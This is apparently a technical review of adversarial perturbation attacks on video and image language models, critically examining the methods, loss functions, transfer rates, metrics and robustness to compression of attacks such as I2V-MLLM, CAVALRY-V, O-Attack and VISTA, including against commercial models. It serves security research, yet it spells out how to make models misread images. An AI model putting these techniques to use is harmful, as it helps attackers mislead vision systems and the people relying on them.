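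The attacker adds the three losses with equal weight and runs projected gradient descent for 50 steps of one level each, with a limit of 16 levels. The perturbation starts from random values, which avoids the zero gradient in FMM-Attack's pseudocode. The loss does not use the surrogate's language model.

In the last step, the attacker copies each key frame's perturbation onto the other frames of its clip. Every frame of the video is then perturbed, so the attacker no longer has to guess which frames the model will sample.

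The attacker in these experiments does know the test questions and their answers, because the sentence in the second projector loss comes from them. This seems to matter little. When Huang and colleagues replaced the sentences with the bare questions, the average success rate fell from 49.4% to 48.3%. Perturbations computed for question answering also made captions worse. GPT-4o-mini graded the captions from 0 to 100, and the average fell from 54.2 to 7.0 for VideoChat and from 62.0 to 38.0 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. But nobody has measured the full attack with text unrelated to the questions the model then has to answer.

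### How well do the perturbations transfer?

The table gives attack success rates on MSVD-QA. The first four rows use the Vanilla attack, with a video model as the surrogate. The fifth uses I2V, an older attack on video classifiers that disturbs every frame's features in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

| Surrogate | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
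| Chat-UniVi | 56.3% (itself) | 12.6% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 9.3% | 52.5% (itself) | 5.2% | 24.9% |
| VideoChat | 7.4% | 7.9% | 68.9% (itself) | 20.7% |
| Video-LLaMA | 11.6% | 25.3% | 15.1% | 64.1% (itself) |
| CLIP (I2V) | 32.2% | 33.4% | 41.1% | 36.5% |
| BLIP-2 (I2V-MLLM) | 48.4% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 74.9% |

A perturbation computed on one video model works on 52% to 69% of questions for that model, but on only 5% to 25% for the others. I2V-MLLM averages 58.0% across four models that it never used. On Video-LLaMA it reaches 74.9%, compared with 64.1% for the Vanilla attack, which has full access to the model. An attacker with the weights could always compute a perturbation at least as good as a transferred one, so this result mainly shows that the Vanilla attack uses full access poorly, and its 52% to 69% shouldn't be taken as the limit for an attacker with that access.

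Huang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer between video models to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits details of one model's video features that the other models don't share. That is plausible, but the table can't establish it. The Vanilla attack uses the losses of FMM-Attack, so the last row differs from the first four in its losses as well as its surrogate, and it also adds copying. Nobody has tested the losses of I2V-MLLM with a video model as the surrogate.

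The success of I2V-MLLM depends heavily on the perturbation limit. Its average success rate was 58.0% at a limit of 16 levels, 40.7% at 8, 25.6% at 4 and 18.2% at 2. Attacking without the model's weights requires a more visible perturbation. Zhang and colleagues, who had full access to Qwen3-VL, needed only one level to replace the content of many videos, which is a harder task, though they attacked a different model.

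### What copying contributes

Without copying, I2V-MLLM averaged 32.7%. Plain copying raised this to 58.0%, with the largest gain on VideoChat, from 23.7% to 63.1%. Huang and colleagues also tried two more elaborate methods. One uses optical flow to shift the pattern with whatever moves in the picture, and averaged 42.7%. The other blends the patterns of the two nearest key frames and reached 52.6%.

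Blending weakens the perturbation because the patterns of neighbouring key frames may cancel each other out. If one raises a pixel by 16 levels and the next lowers it by 16, that pixel is unchanged in the frame halfway between them. Shifting a pattern may spoil it, since the attacker computed it for a fixed grid of patches and the shift moves it across their borders. Plain copying avoids both problems, and the underlying picture barely changes over a tenth of a second. Copying ignores movement yet works best, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on motion.

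Copying the perturbation across frames helps much less if it transfers poorly between models. When Huang and colleagues added copying to the Vanilla attack, with Video-LLaMA as the surrogate, average success on the other three models rose from 17.3% to 21.6%, compared with a 25-point gain for I2V-MLLM. An attacker therefore has to overcome both the sampling mismatch and the perturbation's weak effect on the target's encoder.

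### Which surrogate works best?

Among the three surrogates with a Q-Former, BLIP-2 averaged 58.0%, InstructBLIP 53.6% and MiniGPT-4 53.9%. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, which Huang and colleagues class as having a linear projector, averaged about 48%. (The paper gives 46.7% for mPLUG-Owl, but the four results it lists average 48.5%.) Huang and colleagues conclude that interaction between image and text in the projector is critical for transfer.

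The results for each target suggest a simpler reason for much of this gap, which is that some surrogates and targets share components. VideoChat and Video-LLaMA both reuse BLIP-2's vision encoder and Q-Former. On these two, the Q-Former surrogates averaged 64.6% and the linear ones 53.5%. On Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which have neither part, the averages were 45.7% and 42.9%. The Q-Former surrogates' advantage therefore falls from about 11 points to about three when the target lacks these components. The attacks on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA were only partly black-box, since BLIP-2 shares some of their weights. An attacker facing a model of unknown origin should expect something closer to the 47% that BLIP-2 averaged on the other two.

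A shared encoder isn't enough, though. The I2V attack used a CLIP encoder of the same size as LLaVA-NeXT-Video's, but reached only 33.4% on that model. I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2, which has a different encoder, reached 45.5%.

To support their choice of BLIP-2 as the surrogate, Huang and colleagues also track how far its features move from the original as the attack proceeds, do the same for each target model, and correlate the two curves. All correlations exceed 0.90, and for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA they are exactly 1. The high values are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that change steadily in the same direction over 50 steps will correlate strongly. The values of exactly 1 fit the explanation that the attack transfers to these two models because they share parts with BLIP-2.

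### What does the attack success rate count?

When Huang and colleagues computed FMM-Attack perturbations on VideoChat and tested them on Chat-UniVi, the success rate was 8.1%. Chat-UniVi's accuracy on the same altered videos rose from 60.9% to 61.8%.

Out of 1,000 questions, Chat-UniVi answers 609 correctly on the clean videos. On the altered videos, it gets 49 of those wrong but correctly answers 58 that it had previously gotten wrong, for a total of 618. The 8.1% attack success rate counts only the 49. These results give no evidence that the attack did any damage, since about as many answers improved as got worse.

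This turnover can be large. On MSRVTT-QA, another set of questions about short clips, the same attack transferred from three other models to Video-LLaMA with success rates of 30% to 33%, yet Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose from 31.4% to between 31.9% and 32.6%. Even with full access to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, FMM-Attack was counted as successful on 28.6% of questions while the model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 29.9%.

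*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through sound, uses the same definition and argues that it captures "genuine attack-induced failures" because it excludes questions the model already got wrong. But the definition still includes questions whose correct answers were unstable, where any change to the pixels, or just asking again, might have led to a wrong answer.

Some of the instability lies in the judge. *TS-LLaVA* (2024), which introduces a way to compress video for image models, includes a small test of this. GPT-3.5 had marked one answer from MSVD-QA as correct, but when it judged the same answer 50 more times, it marked it correct 8 times and wrong 42 times. The question was what someone was kicking into the goal, and the answer was a muddled description of a football match that did mention the ball. A second answer, from another dataset, was marked correct 38 times out of 50. Two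 examples can't give an error rate, but a judge this inconsistent would count some attacks as successful even if the model's answer hadn't changed.

Using the same judge before and after the attack doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a judge's leniency can depend on the kind of answer, which an attack changes. *Lost in Time* (2024), a paper on video benchmarks, compared GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 as judges. Llama 3 gave much higher scores than GPT-3.5 did to models that received only text or a single image, but similar or lower scores to video models.

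The net loss of correct answers is a useful check on the success rate. The table averages the accuracies that Huang and colleagues report for MSVD-QA.

| Attack | Success rate | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Correct answers lost, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMM-Attack from VideoChat, on three other models | 14.7% | 54.6% | 55.7% | none |
| I2V with CLIP, on four models | 35.8% | 56.0% | 47.8% | 15% |
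| I2V-MLLM with BLIP-2, on four models | 58.0% | 56.0% | 26.8% | 52% |

I2V-MLLM passes this check. Its effect shrinks only from 58% to 52%, and its lead over the older image attack grows, because most of that attack's measured success was turnover. Net loss understates an attack's effect, though, because a lucky guess on an altered video cancels a real failure. The second row is puzzling because its two figures for VideoChat are consistent only if more than a third of the questions that the model had got wrong came out right under attack. The share was about a tenth with I2V-MLLM. The success rates and accuracies may come from separate runs or separate calls to the judge.

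Turnover also inflates the weakest results. Attacks from other video models that left Video-LLaMA's accuracy on MSVD-QA almost unchanged still scored about 21%. The 23.1% that FMM-Attack reached by altering a tenth of the frames is barely higher, and turnover could also account for much of the 26.1% that I2V-MLLM reached on the same model with a limit of two levels. These models' answers are also sensitive to the question. Changing one character in each question, chosen to do the most harm, flipped 37.1% of correct answers on average with the video untouched.

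The accuracies are also preferable because some of the success rates changed between versions of the paper. In the first version of *Image-based Multimodal Models as Intruders* (2025), five of the twelve success rates for I2V-MLLM on MSRVTT-QA were lower than in the final version, by exactly 3, 4, 6, 8 and 8 points. The accuracies and grades beside them are the same in both versions. The final paper doesn't explain the change. Huang and colleagues' March 2026 abstract still gives the old average of 58.26% for BLIP-2, while the table gives 60.76%.

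Other researchers have found ways to separate an attack's effect from turnover. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), which tests how video models answer from partial evidence, asks each question twice in the same run and measures every effect against the repeated answer. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a decision-making model, attacks a question only if the model gets it right in at least two clean attempts, and counts the attack as a success only if at least two of three attacked answers are wrong. It also reports a noise floor of 0.17%, the share of answers that were wrong without any attack. Testing a video attack this way would take about three times as many answers from the model, plus a control with random noise of the same strength. Huang and colleagues report neither repeated clean answers nor a noise control.

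For CAVALRY-V, Zhang and colleagues count lost benchmark points because they consider "answer flipping" too simple. Counting points lets gains and losses cancel, but it merges different kinds of failure into one score. In the work on Qwen3-VL, one of the attacks compared, with a limit of 16 levels, made the model deny the original content in 74.2% of videos but name the attacker's content as the main subject in only 3.9%. An untargeted success rate does not distinguish a model that can no longer recognise the garlic from one that confidently reports sugar.

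### Old targets and missing tests

VideoChat and Video-LLaMA appeared in spring 2023, Chat-UniVi in November 2023 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video in 2024. Huang and colleagues tested all four with Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023. These systems are old by late 2026. Qwen3-VL has only a small two-layer network where BLIP-2 has a Q-Former. The part of I2V-MLLM that compares frames with text works inside the Q-Former, which current models have mostly abandoned, although the version with linear surrogates shows that the attack can work without it.

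Nobody appears to have repeated the I2V-MLLM attack on newer models. The CAVALRY-V experiments covered more recent models but did not include I2V-MLLM among their four comparison attacks. The 2026 work on Qwen3-VL cites I2V-MLLM without running it.

Research on still images gives some reason to expect lower success rates on newer models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an older surrogate model to compute changes to images and their captions, then asked other models whether each image and caption matched. The four attacks it compared succeeded on 90% to 94% of pairs with LLaVA-Mistral-7B, but on only 51% to 71% with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This task is much simpler than answering questions about a video, and two models are too few to show a trend. Still, a 58% success rate on models from 2023 and 2024 is poor evidence for a similar rate on models from 2026.

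Huang and colleagues tested no defences. Their appendix covers captioning, combined attacks on video and question, and many attack settings, but they didn't compress, resize or re-encode any altered video before giving it to a model. Such processing might weaken the attack considerably, judging by their results for smaller perturbation limits. If it reduced a perturbation of 16 levels to the equivalent of 4, and the attack then behaved like one computed with a limit of 4, the average success rate would fall from 58.0% to 25.6%, part of which is turnover.

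## Do the attacks reach commercial models?

Huang and colleagues tested only old, open models. A commercial model is harder to attack because the attacker can't inspect its parts, and the company's software may resize or compress the video before the model processes it. In July 2025, Zhang and colleagues published CAVALRY-V, an attack on seven video models, two of them commercial (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash).

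### A network that produces the perturbation

Projected gradient descent starts from scratch on every video. For the one-minute cooking clip, I2V-MLLM would run 50 steps on each of 540 key frames, or 27,000 forward and backward passes through an image encoder. Stronger attacks take longer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 245 seconds per still image on a single graphics card, so the clip's 1,800 frames would take about five days at that rate.

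CAVALRY-V does the expensive work once, in advance. Zhang and colleagues train a second neural network, the generator G, which takes a frame and outputs a perturbation of the same size:

altered frame = frame + G(frame), with every value of G(frame) between −16 and +16

The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again, while shortcuts carry fine detail from the first half to the second. During training, the gradient passes back through the surrogate model and the altered frame into the generator, but only the generator's weights change.

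Once the generator is trained, the attacker needs neither a gradient nor a question. The generator processes up to 300 frames at a time, so the cooking clip would take six passes. Videos of several minutes take seconds. It treats each frame as a separate still image and, like I2V-MLLM, alters all of them. However, unlike gradient descent, it can't test a pattern on the surrogate and improve it for a particular frame.

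### Three losses

The surrogate is the one-billion-parameter version of InternVL-2.5. Training tries to make a weighted sum of three losses as large as possible:

semantic loss = −average of log P(next token of the correct answer)

visual loss = ‖E(V) − E(V + G(V))‖²

auxiliary loss = ‖F(V) − F(V + G(V))‖²

total = 0.1 × semantic loss + 20 × visual loss + 10 × auxiliary loss

The semantic loss is an output loss. The surrogate receives the altered picture, the question and the correct answer up to some point, and P is the probability it gives to the next correct token. If that token is "garlic", it adds 0.11 to the loss at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. The generator learns to raise this loss, which makes correct answers unlikely without steering the model towards any particular wrong one.

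The other two are representation losses. E is the surrogate's vision encoder, and F is a ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, trained on attacked pictures to make it harder to fool. The features of such a network change more smoothly as the pixels change. Zhang and colleagues expect that a perturbation which changes these features will work on more models, because it can't depend on the quirks of one encoder.

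The weights don't show how much each loss matters, because the three losses have different magnitudes before weighting. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by hand and didn't test the losses separately, because training the generator took so much compute. It is therefore unclear which loss contributes most. Both representation losses use squared distance, the weaker choice in Mei and colleagues' experiments.

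### From captions to videos

Training has three rounds. The first uses LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The question is always "Describe what you see in this image", and the caption is the correct answer. With 64 images per step and 1.4 million steps, the generator processes about 90 million images, less than a quarter of the collection.

The second round makes 20 passes through LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of dialogues about images. The questions vary, so the generator has to disturb more than the main subject of a picture. The third round uses Video-MME. Each batch contains frames from one video, with the same question and answer, which should encourage similar perturbations on neighbouring frames.

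Zhang and colleagues found that the finished generator lowered all the models' scores more than one that had only the first round of training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dialogues from that of the videos, so the whole gain could come from the more varied questions.

### How far do the scores fall?

The main test uses MMBench-Video, a benchmark of free-form questions about videos of 30 seconds to six minutes. A judge grades each answer from 0 to 3, and the score is the average. A lower score means a stronger attack.

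| Model | Clean video | Best rival attack | CAVALRY-V | Fall from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 10% |

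The abstract gives an average improvement of 22.8% over the best rival attack. This figure compares the total drops in score over the seven models, which are 1.13 points for CAVALRY-V and 0.92 for the best rivals. The scores themselves fall by about a tenth. GPT-4.1 mini's score drops by 0.18 points, which is equivalent to one answer in 17 going from full marks to zero, or 18 answers in 100 each losing one point.

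The generator's advantage over much simpler methods is also small. X-Transfer, a universal perturbation, was the best rival or tied for best on six of the seven models. Its developers published one fixed pattern, which Zhang and colleagues added unchanged to every frame of every video. This lowered the seven scores by a total of 0.89 points, almost four fifths of the reduction CAVALRY-V achieved, and the addition was the only computation needed for each video. On GPT-4.1 mini, the two attacks differed by 0.01 points.

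The comparison also put some of the other attacks at a disadvantage. AnyAttack, another generator, was trained to make a model describe a particular image, so Zhang and colleagues gave it random images as targets. For CWA, an iterative attack, they saved time by computing only one perturbation for each second of video.

The two commercial results are less certain than the others because Zhang and colleagues seem to have tested the commercial models on far fewer questions. In the hallucination category, all 12 scores for the commercial models are multiples of 0.25, as they would be with four questions. The scores for the open models don't follow this pattern.

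GCMA, a 2023 generator for fooling video classifiers, was the weakest attack in the comparison. It lowered the open models' scores by at most 0.02 points, but it lowered Gemini's by 0.11 and GPT-4.1 mini's by 0.08. Either the commercial models react more to almost any disturbance, or they happened to do unusually well on the clean videos. If they happened to do well, part of CAVALRY-V's effect on them would also be chance. A test with random noise would help distinguish between these explanations, but the published scores don't include one.

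There is no blank-video control either. Models can answer some questions without the video, so a drop of a tenth could understate the damage. If a model scored 0.8 on black frames and 1.6 on clean ones, a drop of 0.16 would be a tenth of its clean score but a fifth of what the video contributed.

### Which answers survive the attack?

In one case that Zhang and colleagues present in detail, the model misidentified a Mercedes-Benz as a Fiat after the attack. In two other answers, it described what was on the screen correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Only the fourth answer, an explanation of non-Newtonian fluids which relied on the model's training, remained correct.

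The scores by category, which are stronger evidence than one example, also show that the attack does the most damage when the answer has to come from the picture. Averaged over the five open models, the score for recognising objects fell by 19%, from 1.70 to 1.37. The score for common-sense reasoning fell by less than 5%, and the score for logical reasoning, which includes arithmetic, didn't fall at all.

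Reading on-screen text is an exception. It depends entirely on the picture, yet the open models' average score fell by only 5%. Perhaps printed letters contrast so strongly with their background that a change of 16 levels barely affects them. The commercial models lost about a fifth of their score in the same category, though that result is probably based on far fewer questions.

This suggests that, for the cooking clip, the attack would be more likely to cause a wrong answer to "Which vegetable is in the pan?" than to "Why do cooks add garlic after onions?" A caption reading "Add 3 cloves of garlic" might also protect the first answer.

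### Newer commercial models, but only still images

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old by late 2026. No published experiment appears to have tested altered video on a current Claude model or on any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. The newest tests of transfer to commercial models use still images, and their results are much stronger than CAVALRY-V's.

Nie and colleagues published O-Attack, a targeted attack that alters one photograph so that a model describes a different one, in September 2026. It uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates. Earlier targeted attacks compared features only at CLIP's last layer. Nie and colleagues measured how closely CLIP's layers resemble those of two open target models, and found that some layers just before the last resemble them more closely than the last layer does. O-Attack therefore moves the altered photograph's features towards those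 of the other photograph at several late layers at once.

At each of 300 steps, O-Attack also crops the picture in ten random ways and switches off random parts of the surrogates. This produces many similarity scores, and the attack looks for a perturbation that makes their average high and their variance low:

loss = −average similarity + λ × variance

Suppose one perturbation has similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 on the three surrogates, while another has 0.4 on all three. Both average 0.4, but the variances are 0.13 and 0. The attack selects the second perturbation, because a perturbation that works moderately well on every surrogate is more likely to work on an unknown model.

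The table gives results for three commercial models. An attack succeeds if a judge rates the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and target photographs above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the models answered questions about altered photographs.

| Model | Success, limit 8 | Success, limit 12 | Success, limit 16 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
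|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% | 69.6% | 21.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% | 45.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 67% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 22.3% |

The paper's references suggest that "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that "Gemini 3.1" is Flash-Lite, a small and cheap version. O-Attack succeeded on 77.1% of images across ten models that Nie and colleagues class as commercial, although some, such as Kimi K2.5, have public weights. It also succeeded on 88.3% of images for Qwen3-VL and 77.5% for Molmo2. Both are video language models, but here they received single photographs.

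Accuracy is the best measure for comparing O-Attack with CAVALRY-V, because any wrong answer lowers it. O-Attack lowered the average accuracy of six models from 60.7% to 16.1%, a fall of almost three quarters. CAVALRY-V lowered scores by a tenth with the same limit of 16 levels.

The difference could have several causes. O-Attack computes a new perturbation for every image, while CAVALRY-V relies on what its generator learned. AnyAttack, the only generator Nie and colleagues tested, succeeded on 2.1% of images. O-Attack also uses three surrogates, and its success rate on the six models fell from 81.4% to 60.0% when it used one. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) likewise combines three CLIP surrogates with random changes to the input when attacking the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. CAVALRY-V used one small surrogate, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a larger one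 would have made the attack stronger.

Computing an O-Attack perturbation for each second of the cooking clip would take about four hours on one graphics card, which is slow but practical. Nobody appears to have tried this, so it isn't known whether 60 separately computed perturbations would make a model give one consistent false description. A model that combines evidence from many frames might detect contradictions between them.

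### How much do the success rates depend on the test?

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that first finds which parts of an image matter most. It covers parts of the image with grey squares, asks a model to describe what is left and measures how much the description changes. It then puts more of the perturbation where the description changed most. When the open model Qwen3-VL described the covered images, VISTA succeeded on 93% of images for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the target model described them instead, at 121 queries and about 15 to 21 cents per image, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

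These figures count an attack as successful if the similarity is at least 0.3, a looser standard than the 0.5 for O-Attack. For the version that queries the target, the rates depend on the threshold as follows:

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |

Human ratings give the looser threshold some support. Three people read 300 of the models' answers without knowing the judge's verdicts and counted 77.7% of the attacks as successful, compared with 79.3% for the judge at 0.3. But the descriptions usually matched only part of the target. When the attacker queried GPT-5 directly, 91% of the model's descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the target, but only 22% contained all three. For example, the model might describe an altered picture of garlic as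 "a bowl of something white" when the target was "a bowl of sugar on a wooden table".

The two papers also report different results for M-Attack, an older attack that both tested. Nie and colleagues found that it succeeded on 42.8% of images against Claude 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that it succeeded on only 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though their looser threshold should have produced a higher rate. The papers used different surrogates and image sets, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested only 100 images of 224 by 224 pixels. Because the rates differ almost fivefold, neither paper can give a reliable success rate for Claude in general, though both show that some attacks succeed.

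Letting a model reason for longer before it answers didn't reliably protect it. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the version of VISTA that doesn't query the target, and its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 64% without extended thinking and 60% with it. A model that reasons about a picture still starts from the features the attack altered, so extra reasoning may only make the false description more coherent.

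### Are commercial models more robust than open ones?

Trust-videoLLMs is a broader benchmark and does use video. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked 23 models, 18 open and five commercial, on 30 tasks, including several kinds of disturbance. For the adversarial part, they picked key frames by even spacing and by optical flow, computed perturbations with the transfer attack MI-CWA, and asked the models to classify and caption the videos.

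The table gives the ranks of the commercial models, where 1 is the most robust and 12 is the middle rank. The second column covers unfamiliar kinds of video and natural noise, and the third covers reordered or missing frames. The last column covers conflicts between video and text, such as a misleading prompt.

| Model | Adversarial video | Unfamiliar or noisy video | Disturbed frame order | Conflicting inputs |
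|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The commercial models handled conflicting inputs well, with an average rank of 4.8 out of 23 models. On adversarial video their average rank was 13.2, slightly worse than the middle. The most robust model on adversarial video was MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small open model. Across all 23 models, the correlation between rank on adversarial video and overall rank was 0.019, so a model's general trustworthiness on this benchmark was practically no help in predicting how well it withstood perturbations.

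Video-ChatGPT ranked ninth on adversarial video, ahead of four of the five commercial models, even though it came last on both measures of how well a model understands video. It may have ranked well because it uses little of what is in a video, so an attacker's changes have little effect on its answers. Ranks also don't show how much the models' scores differ. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro are closely related models ranked 11 places apart, which could mean that one is much more robust or that many models have nearly equal scores.

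All five commercial models have since had several successors, so the benchmark can't show how current models would handle altered video. But its results give no reason to assume that keeping a model's weights secret makes it robust to such video.

### Does a perturbation survive an upload?

Websites that accept video usually compress it again and often reduce its resolution. Both steps remove fine detail, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies.

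Halving the width and height of a video averages each block of four pixels into one. Suppose an attack has shifted each of the four by 16 levels, up or down. After resizing, the average size of the change is 6 levels if the directions are random, but still 16 if all four pixels moved the same way. A perturbation made of smooth patches should therefore survive resizing much better than one that changes from pixel to pixel.

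An attack that works with a limit of 16 levels may fail with a limit of 6. VISTA succeeded on 70% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 16, but on only 5% with a limit of 8. Against GPT-5, the rate fell only from 97% to 82%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested whether their perturbations survive common changes to an image, using 50 altered pictures and GPT-5. Without processing, 94% of the attacks succeeded. After JPEG compression at three quality settings, the rates were 90% to 96%. Random noise lowered the rate to 68%, and replacing each pixel with an average of its surroundings lowered it to 56%.

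Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels had almost no effect, with rates of 96% and 94%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original pictures were 224 by 224 pixels and both settings apparently enlarged them, which discards almost nothing. The paper doesn't test shrinking the pictures, which a video website might do and which would be a harder test.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand through the web pages of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and report that 92% of the attacks worked. This shows that perturbations can survive the services' image processing. But the same version of the attack had an average success rate of only 79% across the three models in the main experiment. Uploading a picture through a web page is unlikely to make an attack stronger, so the 100 selected pictures were probably easier cases than average.

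JPEG results don't carry over directly to video, because JPEG compresses each picture separately, while a video codec such as H.264 stores only occasional frames in full. It builds the rest from neighbouring frames by recording how blocks of the picture have moved, plus a correction stored coarsely to save space. A perturbation that changes with every frame has to fit into these corrections. One that stays the same might survive better, at least where the scene doesn't move. If so, re-encoding would damage a generator's output more than a fixed pattern like that of X-Transfer.

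No one has tested how re-encoding affects the main video attacks. Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and the researchers who attacked Qwen3-VL report no experiments with re-encoded video. Zhang and colleagues also don't state in which format they saved CAVALRY-V's altered videos. If they used ordinary compressed files, compression removed some of the perturbation before any model received it, which would help explain the small drops in score. If they used uncompressed frames, the attack might have even less effect on a video that someone uploads. The test on GPT-4.1 mini couldn't show how the attack affects uploaded videos, because that model accepts images but not video files and must have received separate frames.

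## Do the attacks exploit motion and order, or only the separate frames?

An attack on the separate frames of the cooking clip might make the model mistake garlic for sugar. An attack on the relations between frames could leave the garlic recognisable but make the model answer that it went into the pan before the onions. Several attacks include a loss meant to disturb motion or order, but it is less clear that these losses cause much of the damage.

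### Earlier attacks on video classifiers

The first attacks on how models handle time targeted video classifiers, which assign a clip one label, such as "playing basketball". *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) attacked classifiers that ran an image network on each of 40 frames and passed the results to a recurrent network, which goes through the frames in sequence and keeps a running memory. The attack used the same penalty on altered frames that FMM-Attack used six years later. Altering only the first frame changed the label of 59.7% of videos. Altering the first four changed 91.8%, and altering the first eight changed all of them, though the changes had to be larger when fewer frames were altered.

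The recurrent network's memory carried the disturbance from the altered frames into the clean ones. In tests by Wei and colleagues, perturbations from one recurrent network fooled another on 82% to 97% of videos, compared with 67% to 77% for a classifier that averaged the frames. The current video language models described here have no recurrent network between the frames and the language model, so the effect of a single altered frame can't spread in the same way.

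In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) instead altered every frame. They used an image classifier and ordinary photographs to compute 32 universal patterns, which the attacker adds to successive frames, repeating the sequence until the video ends. One loss makes each altered picture unlike the original, and another makes pictures with neighbouring patterns unlike each other, so that an image model represents frames a fraction of a second apart as unrelated.

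This attack changed the label of 79.3% of videos on average across six classifiers, compared with 65.9% for a similar attack without the loss between neighbouring frames. The two attacks also used different amounts of random noise in training, but Kim and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, adding the loss helped more than adding noise. This is fairly good evidence that breaking the similarity between frames works on video classifiers.

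Two alternating patterns worked about as well as 32 on the classifiers, but frame sampling could undo the alternation in a video language model. A model that samples one frame per second from a 30-frame-per-second video takes every thirtieth frame, so it would get the same pattern each time.

### How TVA works

The Transferable Video Attack (TVA) applies a similar idea to video language models. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has only the public vision encoder on which the target was built. The attack is therefore only partly black-box, although it needs no question, answer or language model and sends the target no queries. For Video-LLaVA, the encoder is LanguageBind, which processes several frames together.

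TVA runs 20 steps of one level each, with a limit of 8 levels, and tries to make the sum of three losses as large as possible. If zᵢ stands for the encoder's features for frame i of the original video and z′ᵢ for those of the altered frame, the losses are:

embedding loss = sum of |z′ − z| over all features

contrastive loss = average of −log [exp(zᵢ · z′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ / τ)], averaged with the same expression after swapping z and z′

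temporal consistency loss = average of 1 − cos(z′ₜ, z′ₜ₊₁)

The embedding loss is an ordinary representation loss. The temporal consistency loss grows as neighbouring altered frames become less alike, as in the attack by Kim and colleagues.

The fraction in the contrastive loss can be read as a probability. Given an original frame, it is the chance of picking out the altered version of that frame from among all the altered frames. Suppose a clip has two frames, the similarity of the first frame to its own altered version is 0.9, and its similarity to the other altered frame is 0.5. With a temperature τ of 0.1, which exaggerates such differences, the probability is 98% and the loss is 0.02. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.4 and 0.6, the probability falls to 12% and the loss rises to 2.1. The altered garlic frame now looks more like some other moment in the clip than like itself.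 (The paper describes this loss as aligning the original and altered features, but that is what minimising it would do, and the paper's own update rule maximises it.)

Lu and colleagues justify the contrastive loss with an argument about mismatched gradients. The gradient at the pixels is a product of one term per layer. Fine-tuning the encoder for a new task changes every term, so the attacker's gradient differs from the target's by

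∏(∇fᵢ + ∇hᵢ) − ∏∇fᵢ

where ∇fᵢ is the term for layer i of the public encoder and ∇hᵢ is the change from fine-tuning. Small changes can add up. If each term were a single number and fine-tuning raised it by 5%, the product over 12 layers would grow by 80%. That alone wouldn't matter, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. In a real network the terms are matrices, and changing them can also flip signs, so that some of the attacker's steps go the wrong way.

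This explains why a perturbation may transfer poorly, but the formula doesn't include the contrastive loss, so it can't show that this loss corrects the mismatch. The encoder was also frozen in the tests on language models, which leaves a mismatch only in the parts after it.

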